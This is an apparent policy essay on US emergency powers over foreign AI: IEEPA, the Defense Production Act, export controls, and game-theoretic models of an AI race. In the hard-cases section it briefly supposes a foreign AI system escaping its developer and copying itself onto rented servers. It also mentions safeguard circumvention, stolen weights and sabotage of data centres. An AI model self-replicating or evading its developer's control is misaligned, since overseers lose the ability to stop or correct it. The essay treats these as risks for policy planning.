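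Wasil and his co-authors want intelligence agencies to look for signs of a planned theft, such as messages showing that a foreign government knows about the model. A theft is easier to detect afterwards, but by then the government can do little, because recalling the weights would probably require the cooperation of everyone who had a copy. With enough warning, the government could lock down the data centre, negotiate with the suspected thief or disrupt the thief's computer operations. For the most dangerous systems, it could require the work to take place in a secure national laboratory on computers with no outside connection.

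For a model that is starting to improve itself rapidly, they recommend three steps within 48 hours:

- stop further development of the system;
- secure its weights;
- bring together AI and national security experts.

This plan works only if the government has authority over the developer. The U.S. government could send officials to a company in San Francisco, but it would have to persuade the Chinese government to do the same in Hangzhou.

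Most of the ten recommendations from Wasil and colleagues are about preparing for emergencies. Officials would regularly interview employees at AI companies, place inspectors inside them and run a hotline for staff who see something alarming. A new office would forecast dangerous abilities, write response plans and hold drills. The plans would include "triggers", or conditions agreed in advance for activating them. Governments would also be able to warn each other quickly about AI emergencies.

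It is sensible to agree on triggers in advance, because it is hard to define an emergency calmly on the day share prices crash. Agreed triggers would also make it easier to tell a president that a frightening headline does not qualify as an emergency.

The United States has moved backwards on at least one part of this. Wasil and his co-authors counted on Biden's order on AI safety, which required developers to report their safety tests to the federal government, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

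### Four tests

The four tests below are the author's own synthesis and don't come from any statute or published framework. They are stricter than American law, which would let a president declare an emergency over much less. An advance should pass all four to count as an emergency.

1. **The danger exists apart from national rank.** It would remain if the country's own companies matched the foreign advance tomorrow.
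2. **The danger is near.** There is evidence that serious harm could happen within weeks or months.
3. **A power unlocked by the declaration would reduce the danger.** Officials can name the power and explain how it would help.
4. **Ordinary law is too slow.** Existing powers are not enough, and Congress could not pass a new law in time.

| Foreign advance | Danger apart from rank? | Near? | Would an emergency power help? | Is ordinary law too slow? | Emergency? |
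|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheaper model of equal ability | No | No | No | No | No |
| A higher benchmark score | No | No | No | No | No |
| An open-weight model that can attack networks | Yes | Yes | Rarely, once people have copies | Usually not | Usually not |
| Stolen weights of an American model | Yes, if the model is dangerous | Yes | Perhaps, against the thief's suppliers | Perhaps | Possibly |
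| AI research largely automated abroad | Partly | Uncertain | Perhaps, by cutting off supplies | Perhaps | Not without more evidence |
| A foreign system out of its developer's control | Yes | Yes, if it is spreading | Perhaps, by closing its accounts on American servers | Probably | The strongest case |

DeepSeek's R1 belongs in the first row. If a cheap model also makes attacks cheaper, the danger is its ability to attack, and officials should judge it as they would any other model with that ability.

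Aschenbrenner could object that the first test assumes he is wrong, since he thinks a large enough lead is itself the danger. The test should allow for this possibility. If a foreign country could disable American nuclear forces, the United States would be in danger even if it had an equally good system, because both sides would be tempted to strike first. But the evidence would have to concern that specific ability, such as a way to track submarines, and not just a higher score in mathematics.

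### The hard cases

An **open-weight model that can attack networks** easily passes the first two tests. It usually fails the others because a declaration cannot recall copies that have already been downloaded, and hospitals and banks can install security updates without one. A president might still have a reason to act shortly before a company publishes the weights, when a threat of sanctions could persuade it to wait. A later wave of attacks that shut down hospitals could be an emergency, but the president would be responding to the attacks, not to the model's release.

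The seriousness of **stolen weights** depends on what the model can do. The theft of an ordinary chatbot would be an expensive crime. The theft of a model that could design biological weapons or automate AI research would be much more serious, partly because the thief may lack the developer's safeguards or remove them. Sanctions could make it harder for the thief to buy the computing power needed to run and improve the model, but they wouldn't recover the weights. A new declaration may be unnecessary because Barack Obama's April 2015 order declaring an emergency over foreign cyberattacks already covers hackers who steal trade secrets.

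**Automated AI research** is the hardest case because it could matter enormously and leave little visible evidence. Part of the danger doesn't depend on which country is ahead, since a foreign company could lose control of a self-improving system just as an American company could. But automation comes in degrees. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI coding agents already play a crucial part in building new AI, which they see as arguably an early stage of self-improvement. If foreign use of these agents counted as an emergency for the United States, American use would count as one for every other country.

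A government would therefore need evidence that progress abroad had sped up sharply, or that the foreign developer was ignoring signs of danger. It would also have to explain what a declaration would add. The Commerce Department can already restrict chip exports without an emergency, so the strongest reason for new powers would be a gap in those controls, such as computing power that ordinary law did not cover. Waiting for this evidence could be a mistake if AI improved itself within days. That risk is a good reason to write the plan and draft the order now, but not a basis for deciding when a president should sign it.

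A **foreign system out of its developer's control** comes closest to passing all four tests. Suppose an AI system copies itself from a laboratory abroad to rented servers in several countries, including the United States. It would be dangerous whichever country had the best AI, and each day of delay would give it more time to spread. A president could probably use emergency powers over foreign transactions to make American cloud companies close its accounts, and Congress would struggle to pass a law in time.

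A single intrusion by a foreign AI system would not be enough to count as an emergency if the developer could switch the system off. Even in the worst case, the developer's knowledge of the system might be more useful than any power the US government has. The United States should therefore call the developer and its government before declaring an emergency, or at least at the same time.

### Does it matter who built it?

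A hospital's computers are equally vulnerable to an AI model whether a foreign state, a private company or an ally's company trained it. The developer's identity matters more for how likely the developer is to use the model in an attack and what might stop the developer from doing so.

A state that steals a powerful model probably intends to use it, so the danger may be more immediate than if a company had built the same model to sell. A company may also listen to warnings. In August 2026, Z.ai chose to delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it worked on the safeguards. But private ownership offers only limited protection. A foreign government could force a company to hand over its model, and Wasil and his co-authors briefly describe a scenario in which an AI company's leaders use their system to seize power.

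American law would let a president declare an emergency over a British company's model, since it requires only that the threat come largely from abroad. Declaring one would rarely make sense while the British government was willing to help. Britain could inspect the company or stop a release much faster than American sanctions could, and sanctions might make Britain less willing to cooperate.

The developer's nationality matters most to people who worry mainly about which country leads in AI. Aschenbrenner wanted an alliance of democracies to stay ahead, so he would probably welcome a British breakthrough and fear the same one in China. Someone worried about attacks on banks would have less reason to treat the two differently. Japan's finance minister called in the country's largest banks after Anthropic announced Mythos, even though a company from an allied country had built it.

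## What could a government do with a declaration, and would it make AI safer?

An American president who declares an emergency over a foreign AI model mostly gains power over Americans. He can stop them from paying or supplying the foreign developer, but can't make the developer test its model or protect the weights. Any gain in safety would have to come from better security for American models, stronger defences against attack, or rules for American companies, and most of these don't need a declaration. The clearest use of emergency powers for AI so far, the energy emergency of January 2025, was an attempt to help companies build more AI.

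### Cutting off a foreign developer

IEEPA is the main power that a president can't use without a declaration. According to the official text on GovInfo, it lets him "investigate, regulate, or prohibit" foreign currency dealings and certain bank transfers. Other clauses let him freeze foreign property and ban imports and exports. Against a foreign AI company, he would probably use it like this:

1. The president declares the emergency and signs a sanctions order.
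2. The Treasury adds the company to its sanctions list.
3. American banks freeze the company's money, and American cloud providers and app stores stop dealing with it.
4. Many foreign banks drop the company too, because they don't want to lose access to dollars.

Sanctions could badly hurt a company that sells chatbots to Americans or trains its models on American servers, but they would do much less harm to one that has Chinese customers and Chinese funding and already owns its chips. A president could offer to lift the sanctions in return for safety tests, but the company and, in practice, its government would have to agree.

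### Can a president ban a downloadable model?

IEEPA has broad exemptions for information. Congress originally exempted letters, phone calls and other personal communications that transfer nothing of value. In 1988, after officials had seized shipments of magazines and books from countries under embargo, Congress added an exemption for "informational materials", as the court recounts in *Marland v. Trump*. That exemption, as published on OpenJurist, covers imports and exports "regardless of format or medium of transmission" and lists publications, films and photographs among its examples.

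This exemption has defeated one attempt to ban foreign software. In August 2020, Trump used IEEPA to try to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok. Three people who made videos for the app sued, and that October the judge in *Marland v. Trump* blocked the ban because it would probably restrict the videos as well as the app. Many of the bills to ban TikTok that were in Congress by 2023 would have removed the exemption, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023).

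In April 2024, Congress passed a law that required TikTok's Chinese parent company to sell the app or lose the American market. *The Exception That Persists* (Wang and Lee, 2026) describes it as the first federal statute that could remove a major social media platform from the country. After court challenges and several delays by the president, a joint venture with majority American ownership took over TikTok's American operations. Ordinary legislation achieved what the emergency order had not, although it took almost four years longer.

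No court appears to have decided whether an AI model's weights are informational materials. They arguably are, because weights are a list of numbers, the exemption applies to any format, and DeepSeek published R1's weights with a paper explaining how it made the model. But people run weights to get work done rather than reading them like a magazine, so a judge might see them as closer to a machine than to a book.

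A president would have a stronger legal case for restricting paid access. An American company that pays a Chinese developer to run a model on the developer's servers is buying a service, which the exemption covers less obviously. Free downloads are the hardest to ban, both legally and in practice. A ban could also make Americans less safe if it stopped hospitals' security staff from studying a model that criminals abroad were already using to attack hospitals.

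### No tariffs under IEEPA

The Supreme Court narrowed IEEPA further on 20 February 2026, when it held by six votes to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* and a related case that the statute does not authorise tariffs. IEEPA lets a president "regulate" imports, but the majority found that this word does not usually include taxing them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). The majority also found that the other verbs in the same clause, such as "block" and "prohibit", give him no way to raise revenue.

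The government had argued that a president who may ban an import must also be allowed to take the milder step of taxing it. The majority replied that tariffs differ from the other powers in kind, not degree. A president with a valid declaration could therefore ban imports of a foreign AI server under IEEPA but could not put a 10% tariff on it. He might still impose the tariff under a 1962 trade law, which requires a national security investigation but no declared emergency.

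The Court did not question Trump's finding of an emergency. But in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that courts should be sceptical when a president relies on claimed emergencies to take over Congress's powers, according to SCOTUSblog's *Supreme Court strikes down tariffs* (2026). That passage doesn't bind lower courts, but if a president tried to regulate all American AI under a law about foreign transactions, challengers would probably cite it.

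### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act is more useful for speeding up AI, and a president can use most of it without a declaration. The original 1950 law had seven parts. In 1953 Congress kept three and let the powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit expire, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. So a president can't use the Act to seize an AI company. The surviving parts let the government:

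- put its orders at the front of the queue and decide how companies distribute scarce materials;
- expand production through purchases, loans and loan guarantees;
- collect information from companies about industries that matter for defence.

A paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, suggests saving the power to allocate scarce materials for a real emergency, such as a war or an "AI breakout" that gave another nation a decisive advantage. The effect on safety would depend on where the materials went. Sending scarce chips to the leading American developer would speed up its next model, while sending them to government testers, or to teams looking for flaws in hospital software, would probably make the country safer.

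Biden tried to use the Defense Production Act to make AI safer. His October 2023 order on AI required any company training a model with more than 10^26 operations, about 30 times the estimate for DeepSeek's V3, to tell the government about its training plans, its protections for the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. He relied on the Act's power to collect information and declared no new emergency. The order also told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report foreigners who trained large models on their servers. For that part he relied on IEEPA and an existing emergency over cyberattacks, because it concerned dealings with foreigners.

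Republican politicians and some business groups objected that Congress had passed the Act to keep factories supplying the armed forces, and that Biden was using it to regulate software. Defenders answered that the government had long used the same power to survey defence industries, and that it could hardly plan for AI without knowing what companies were building. Surveying what an industry can do is close to the Act's purpose, but a permanent duty to report every large model looks more like regulation. The courts had not settled the question when Trump revoked the order.

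Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, complains that presidents of both parties have turned the Act, a wartime law, into a general tool for subsidising industries they favour. Critics can also point to Trump's use of it on 22 October 2026 to pay for oil infrastructure during the war with Iran, as reported in *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production* (Frudd, 2026).

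It is slightly unclear whether the Act is still in force. Most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), and a bill would extend them by five years. A stopgap law signed that month continues various expiring federal authorities until 11 December, according to Mondaq's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Trump's October order suggests that his lawyers think the Act is still in force, probably because of the stopgap. If the Act lapses, agencies can't issue new priority contracts until Congress renews it, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Act lapsed for several weeks in late 2025.

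### Controlling models and chips without an emergency

For most of the period from 1994 to 2018, the old export law had lapsed, and presidents kept export controls going by declaring an emergency under IEEPA. Congress ended this reliance on emergency powers in 2018 by passing an ordinary statute, the Export Control Reform Act. Two measures in 2026 show how far the Commerce Department can go under that law.

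The department sent the earlier one to Anthropic by letter on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreigner could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the company's strongest models. Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Mythos with more safeguards, to the general public. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it explains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

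Officials feared that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards and could use it to attack networks. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no details, that the demonstration it had seen showed only minor flaws, and that other public models could find them too. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls.

The legal basis was weaker than the speed of the action suggests. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department relied on its powers over emerging technologies and over exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. But the department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled item, and it had told companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees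 in Canada sued.

Private letters of this kind are common in the chip trade with China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but this one was unusually broad.

It's hard to judge whether the shutdown made anyone safer. The government gained more than two weeks to fix the safeguards if it was right about them, but if Anthropic was right, companies that used the models to defend their networks lost a tool without any benefit. The longer-term result is more encouraging. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised to give federal officials its frontier models to test before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common way of scoring attempts to get around safeguards. The government can't easily get the same promises from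 a foreign company such as DeepSeek.

The later measure was aimed at China. Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips can rent them in other countries' data centres. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced chips if they will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power at one data centre, or at several that work together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

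990 × 16 = 15,840 units per chip

12,000,000 / 15,840 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar estimate of about 750. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 750 chips could still train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 in a little over four months. A frontier model would need many more chips.

The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass chips on. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence. Commerce put the rule into force three days after releasing it, much faster than Biden's emergency order on investment, and asked for comments afterwards.

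But ordinary law has a gap here. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) points out that the November rule controls the chips but not the renting of computing. The House of Representatives passed a bill to close the gap in January 2026, by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by early December. A president who didn't want to wait could probably use IEEPA, perhaps under the 2023 emergency, to stop American cloud companies from renting computing to Chinese developers.

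### The energy emergency

Trump declared the energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He found that the country's energy supply was inadequate and called this an "unusual and extraordinary threat". He warned in the order that powering the next generation of technology would make the shortage much worse. The next day, at the announcement of the Stargate data centres, he said he would use emergency declarations to help them get electricity.

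The declaration did not provide money or suspend environmental laws. It told agencies to use the emergency procedures that already existed in those laws. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Energy Emergency Enables Urgent Infrastructure Moves* (2025), Christine Wallace, an executive at the nuclear software company Everstar, lists the main ones:

- The Army Corps of Engineers can issue emergency permits for building in rivers and wetlands.
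- Agencies can approve a project before finishing the usual consultation on endangered species.
- Agencies can shorten environmental reviews.
- The Energy Department can order power plants and grid companies to connect to each other.

The Interior Department went furthest with the reviews. In April 2025 it said it would finish them in 14 to 28 days instead of the usual one or two years. The faster procedures covered oil, gas, coal, uranium, nuclear and hydroelectric power but left out solar and wind. That was strange if the aim was to get electricity to data centres quickly, since solar farms are among the fastest power sources to build.

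Wallace credits the emergency with several early results, including 11 advanced reactor projects and a faster restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island. The evidence for this is mixed. The reactor projects came from a programme that Trump ordered separately in May 2025. Four months before the emergency, the owner of Three Mile Island had already announced the restart, which is meant to supply Microsoft's data centres. An earlier grid connection may have helped speed up the restart. In July 2025, Trump used an ordinary executive order to seek faster permits for data centres themselves.

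Opponents denied that there was an emergency, since American oil production was at a record high. Senate Democrats forced a vote to end it in February 2025 and lost 47 to 52. Fifteen states sued that May over the shortened reviews. Trump still cited the emergency in his October 2026 order on oil infrastructure, for which he also waived some of the normal requirements of the Defense Production Act. The Act allows this during a declared emergency or if the president finds a serious shortage. Trump made that finding too, so he probably didn't need the emergency for the waivers.

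More electricity lets companies run more chips, so the energy emergency probably speeds up American AI if it affects AI at all. It doesn't require companies that get power sooner to test their models or protect the weights. The government could have asked for security measures in return for fast permits, but it didn't. A supporter could still argue that the data centres are safer in Texas than in the Gulf, where American officials can't inspect them.

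### The case for declaring one anyway

Defenders of a declaration argue that it helps a slow government act faster and in concert, because agencies with different priorities get one instruction from the president and officials who might have spent months checking whether they had permission to act know that they have it. Wallace says this is the value of the energy emergency, which she describes as far more than theatre. Companies may also invest sooner if they believe the government will keep buying, and a foreign government may take American warnings more seriously.

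Emergency powers also have a practical advantage over ordinary statutes. A president can renew an emergency alone, whereas the Defense Production Act can lapse because Congress is busy with something else.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, good preparation seems to have mattered more than the emergency declaration. Trump declared an emergency in March 2020 and invoked the Defense Production Act soon afterwards. In July, CNN reported that he was still using the Act sparingly while front-line workers lacked masks and gowns, according to CSET. The Biden administration got more out of the same law by telling companies in advance what it would ask of them and working out the details with them.

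A declaration is also a weak signal of resolve when about 50 national emergencies are already in force. The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was a stronger signal than another emergency over Chinese technology would be, since the models were off the same day. Two weeks later, another American developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to Mayer Brown.

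A declaration would help most with defence. If a foreign model were being used to shut down hospitals, for example, a declaration would let the president call up as many as a million military reservists, including people who work in cybersecurity, for up to two years. Smaller call-ups don't require a declaration.

Rules for American developers would improve safety the most, but emergency powers are least useful for imposing them. No emergency statute clearly lets a president order a company to test a model before release. Congress could pass a law granting that power, and Anthropic itself said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear statutory process.

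A government with more power over AI companies would not always use it to make AI safer. Bove reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in 2026, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare.

| Power | Does it need a declaration? | Whom it binds | Likely effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions on a foreign developer (IEEPA) | Yes | Americans who deal with the developer | Small: may slow the developer but can't make it test |
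| Ban on downloading a foreign model (IEEPA) | Yes, and the exemption for information may still prevent it | People in the United States | Little or none: copies remain abroad |
| Tariffs (IEEPA) | Unavailable even with one | Importers | None |
| Priority orders and subsidies (Defense Production Act) | No, though an emergency can waive some steps | American suppliers and companies that take the money | Usually speeds up AI; helps if spent on testing or defence |
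| Reports on safety tests (Defense Production Act) | No | American developers | Useful, but legally disputed |
| Export controls on chips | No | Chip sellers and data centres abroad | May slow foreign developers but can't make them test |
| Export controls on American models | No, though the courts may disagree about the power itself | American developers | Can stop a dangerous release, but also takes models away from defenders |
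| Faster energy permits | Some do | Federal agencies | Speeds up AI, with no safety conditions so far |
| Large call-up of reservists | Yes | Reservists | Helps with defence during a wave of attacks |
| Required tests before release | No, but it probably needs a new law | American developers | Probably the largest gain |

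## Would a declaration speed up the race?

An emergency declaration over Chinese AI would probably push China to speed up if serious restrictions came with it, and it would give American companies another argument against safety rules. It could still make the race safer if the restrictions set China back far enough. The size of these effects is uncertain because presidents declare emergencies over rivals they are already competing with, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the declaration from those of the existing rivalry.

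### How a declaration could speed things up

The worry is about a chain of events:

1. The president tells the world that the rival's progress in AI is intolerable.
2. The rival's leaders expect restrictions, sabotage or even an attack, and hurry to build advanced AI before these arrive.
3. AI companies at home argue that the country can't afford safety rules during an emergency, and politicians find this hard to resist.

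Any of these steps could fail. Foreign leaders might learn nothing from the declaration and treat it as routine, since about 50 American emergencies are already in force. A declaration with a televised speech and a new sanctions list would be harder to ignore.

For a declaration to speed up the race, the rival must also have resources it isn't yet using. Fear won't make a government go much faster if it is already using all the money, chips and engineers it can find. The rival's leaders must also believe that speed would protect them better than negotiating would.

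A declaration could help companies escape safety rules only where such rules exist. The United States has few federal ones, so a declaration would matter mainly by discouraging Congress and the states from passing more. It could also have the opposite effect, because a frightened public might want stricter rules. Bernie Sanders, for example, used the word "emergency" to argue for a ban on superintelligence.

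### A simple model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model has four main quantities:

- Capability (*c*) is how good a team is at building AI. Chance sets it somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Safety (*s*) is how many precautions a team takes, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
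- A team's score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first.
- Enmity (*e*) is how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 for not at all to 1 for as much as a disaster.

The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows how capable the other is. The leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level *s*. The trailing team can let the leader win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it on average. Or it can reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ and finish first, which is worth about *s* − Δ. It will let the leader win as long as

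s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to

s ≤ Δ / e

The leader can therefore set its safety at its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum of 1, without tempting the other team to overtake it. Armstrong and colleagues give this result for teams that know each other's capabilities.

| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (Δ / e) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
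| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.625 | 37.5% |

The top row can represent the situation before a declaration. If the declaration doubles enmity and changes nothing else, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If it also increases the lead from 0.2 to 0.5, the chance falls to 37.5%, below the original 50%. So in this model, a declaration lowers the risk only if it increases the lead by a larger factor than it increases enmity.

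Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but this calculation depends only on the trailing team's. While American companies are ahead, it therefore depends on how much Chinese leaders dread an American victory. A declaration that calls Chinese progress a threat in itself gives them a reason to dread that victory more.

When the model assigns capabilities at random, μ is 1 and two teams know each other's capabilities, doubling enmity from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the average risk of disaster from about 35% to 59%. A third team raises it further, to about 69%. Merging teams therefore reduces the risk, which would favour a declaration if it led American companies to combine their projects. But a president couldn't force them to merge under the Defense Production Act, and an extra government project would add a team.

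More surprisingly, knowledge makes the race more dangerous. If neither team knew its own capability or the other's, the 59% risk would fall to about 38%, because a team that knows a rival is just behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. A president who announced that China had almost caught up would give American companies that reason, as would official testers who published the same finding. Governments still have reason to test foreign models, since they also need to know which ones can attack a hospital. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

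### What the model leaves out

The model has one race with one winner, and only the winner's precautions matter. Real companies release AI systems every few months and can learn from their mistakes. Even a company in third place could cause a disaster. The model also leaves out war, sabotage and treaties.

More importantly for a declaration, each team's capability is fixed in the model. A real government that felt threatened could spend more on chips and engineers, which would shrink the lead the declaration was supposed to widen. For example, a ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies might set them back six months but then persuade Beijing to pay for new data centres that make up four of those months.

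In the model, the teams also know exactly how dangerous their own shortcuts are. Overconfident teams would take more risks than the model predicts. Precautions also always slow a team down in the model, but in practice some help a leader stay ahead. For example, protecting an AI system's weights from theft improves safety and makes it harder for a rival to catch up.

Nobody can measure enmity between two governments on a scale from 0 to 1, so a president can't use the formula to decide whether to sign a declaration. But the formula does clarify that a supporter has to argue both that the declaration would slow China down and that the delay would outweigh the extra hostility.

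### Does a lead buy time for safety?

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check its systems. This fits the model well, since a longer lead allows more safety. In a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, he wrote that the leader could "cash in" parts of its lead to get safety right.

But the leader has to be willing to slow down. In the model it always is, because it gains nothing from extra speed once the rival has given up. A real government may want to stay as far ahead as possible, and a president who had declared an emergency over Chinese progress would find it awkward to tell voters that American companies were stopping work for half a year. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would care about safety. They argue that he also assumed China would not go to war before the United States finished, and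 that he paid too little attention to the danger that an American monopoly on superintelligence could help a dictator at home.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and concludes that trying to get it first would then be extremely dangerous. If American research leaks, as Manhattan Project research did, China keeps up and the United States has no lead to use for safety work. If it doesn't leak, Chinese leaders may see that they are about to lose their nuclear deterrent, and attack American data centres while they still can.

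Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war:

- China doesn't understand what superintelligence could do. But then China isn't racing to build it, and the United States has no rival to beat.
- The United States keeps its project secret. This is unlikely, because other countries could watch its electricity use, supply chains and staff.
- China expects to win. It would expect this only in a very close race, in which the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

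A lead long enough to allow a safety pause could therefore also be long enough to provoke an attack. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner because the argument uses his own assumptions. A declaration would make the problem worse because the president has to publish it. A Chinese leader who had dismissed superintelligence might take it more seriously after reading that the US government considered it an emergency.

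The argument is weakest on whether China would really attack. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are rational and well informed. Rendall and colleagues point out that many leaders will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, but they think the risk would be much higher if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. War therefore seems unlikely at present, but it would become more likely when a president would be most tempted to declare an emergency.

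Katzke and Futerman describe two other dangers that a large lead could bring, neither of which depends on how China responds. If AI advanced fast enough for one country to overpower every other, it would be harder to control, and the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their fellow citizens.

### Could the threat of sabotage slow the race?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect governments to interfere with each other's projects, but they think the threat of interference could keep the peace. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither side dared to attack because both would be destroyed. A government that saw a rival reaching for complete dominance could respond in stages:

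1. spy on the developers;
2. secretly damage the training data, the software or the chips;
3. openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply through computer networks;
4. bomb the data centre;
5. threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

If every government knows that a rival could wreck its AI project, none has much reason to try for a monopoly. Defending the project would be difficult, because a data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and spies could still get in.

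Hendrycks and colleagues write that a rival with vastly more powerful AI would amount to "a severe national security emergency" for a superpower. They are describing the danger, not a legal declaration.

Deterrence works only if each side knows what the other will not accept. A declaration could help if it named one kind of project for China to avoid, such as an AI that designs its successors without human control. But to satisfy a declaration against Chinese progress in general, like the one in 2023, China would have to stop making progress.

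Relying on sabotage is risky, though. The United States could eventually count Soviet missile launchers by satellite, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is hard to count and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. A government might attack a project that was years away from superintelligence, miss the dangerous one, or find that its cyberattack had done little damage. And a government that expects sabotage may hide its work and hurry to finish it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections and clear warnings to reduce these risks, but the two governments would have to agree to inspections, and a declaration by one of them would make agreement harder.

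### When is it rational to hold back?

Some people regard the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma instead. In a trust dilemma each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with invented numbers, which look like this when the two sides are the United States and China:

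| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| The United States holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
| The United States races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let *p* be the probability American officials assign to China holding back. Holding back is worth 10*p* to the United States on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%. The two sides therefore need only a little trust, and Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect.

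That conclusion depends on valuing holding back together at 10 for each side. If it were worth 3, officials would need to think China at least 50% likely to hold back. If it stayed at 10 but winning alone were worth 12, they would race whatever China did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's fear that either side would secretly break a treaty fits the prisoner's dilemma better. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether a country that reached superintelligence alone would be safe.

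In a trust dilemma, a declaration does harm by reducing trust. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 60% chance that the United States will hold back, and a declaration reduces this to 30%. With the original payoffs, they would still hold back. If the payoff from both sides holding back were only 3, the declaration would lead them to race.

A declaration could also make American leaders more willing to race. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders are 90% sure that they can control superintelligence. They also see a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, which they consider no better than losing control. Building it gives them a 10% chance of the worst outcome and holding back gives them a 20% chance, so they build it. If they had put the chance of a Chinese project at 5%, they would have held back. When a president signs a declaration describing China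 as determined to win, officials find it harder to question the higher estimate, even if the evidence for it is weak.

### An argument against safety rules

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, has studied how companies and politicians use the rivalry at home. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice", or giving up safety oversight in the hope of winning the race. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". OpenAI told the White House that state AI laws could weaken national security. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and supporters warned that the country would lose to China without it.

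Abiri thinks the policy makes sense only if three things are true:

- Going faster produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow companies down a lot.
- The lead improves national security by more than the missing rules harm it.

He rejects all three. He disputes the idea of a lasting lead by citing the performance gap between American and Chinese models, which fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. A large gap can look small in percentages, but estimates in months also suggest that the lead is short.

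He is less convincing on how much rules slow innovation. Much of the research on this question is about pollution, as he acknowledges, and findings about car factories may not apply to AI laboratories. Some safety measures clearly do cause delays. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 kept Anthropic's strongest models from most customers for more than two weeks. A lighter rule, such as a duty to report test results, might take a few days of staff time, and it would be hard to argue that this would let China win the race.

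Abiri sees a similar pattern in China, where officials also describe AI as a contest between great powers. He cites scholars who link this rhetoric to the softening of China's chatbot rules in 2023. But he warns that the government's reasons are hard to know from outside, and that objections from Chinese companies and research institutes explain many of the changes at least as well.

All of these American examples happened without a new emergency declaration over Chinese AI, so companies can make the argument without one. The argument doesn't always work. Congress did not enact the ban on state rules, for example. A declaration would still help the companies, because they could quote the president's finding that Chinese progress was an emergency. Critics could reply that a real emergency is a good reason to make sure American models are safe and hard to steal, and a president could say so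 in the declaration.

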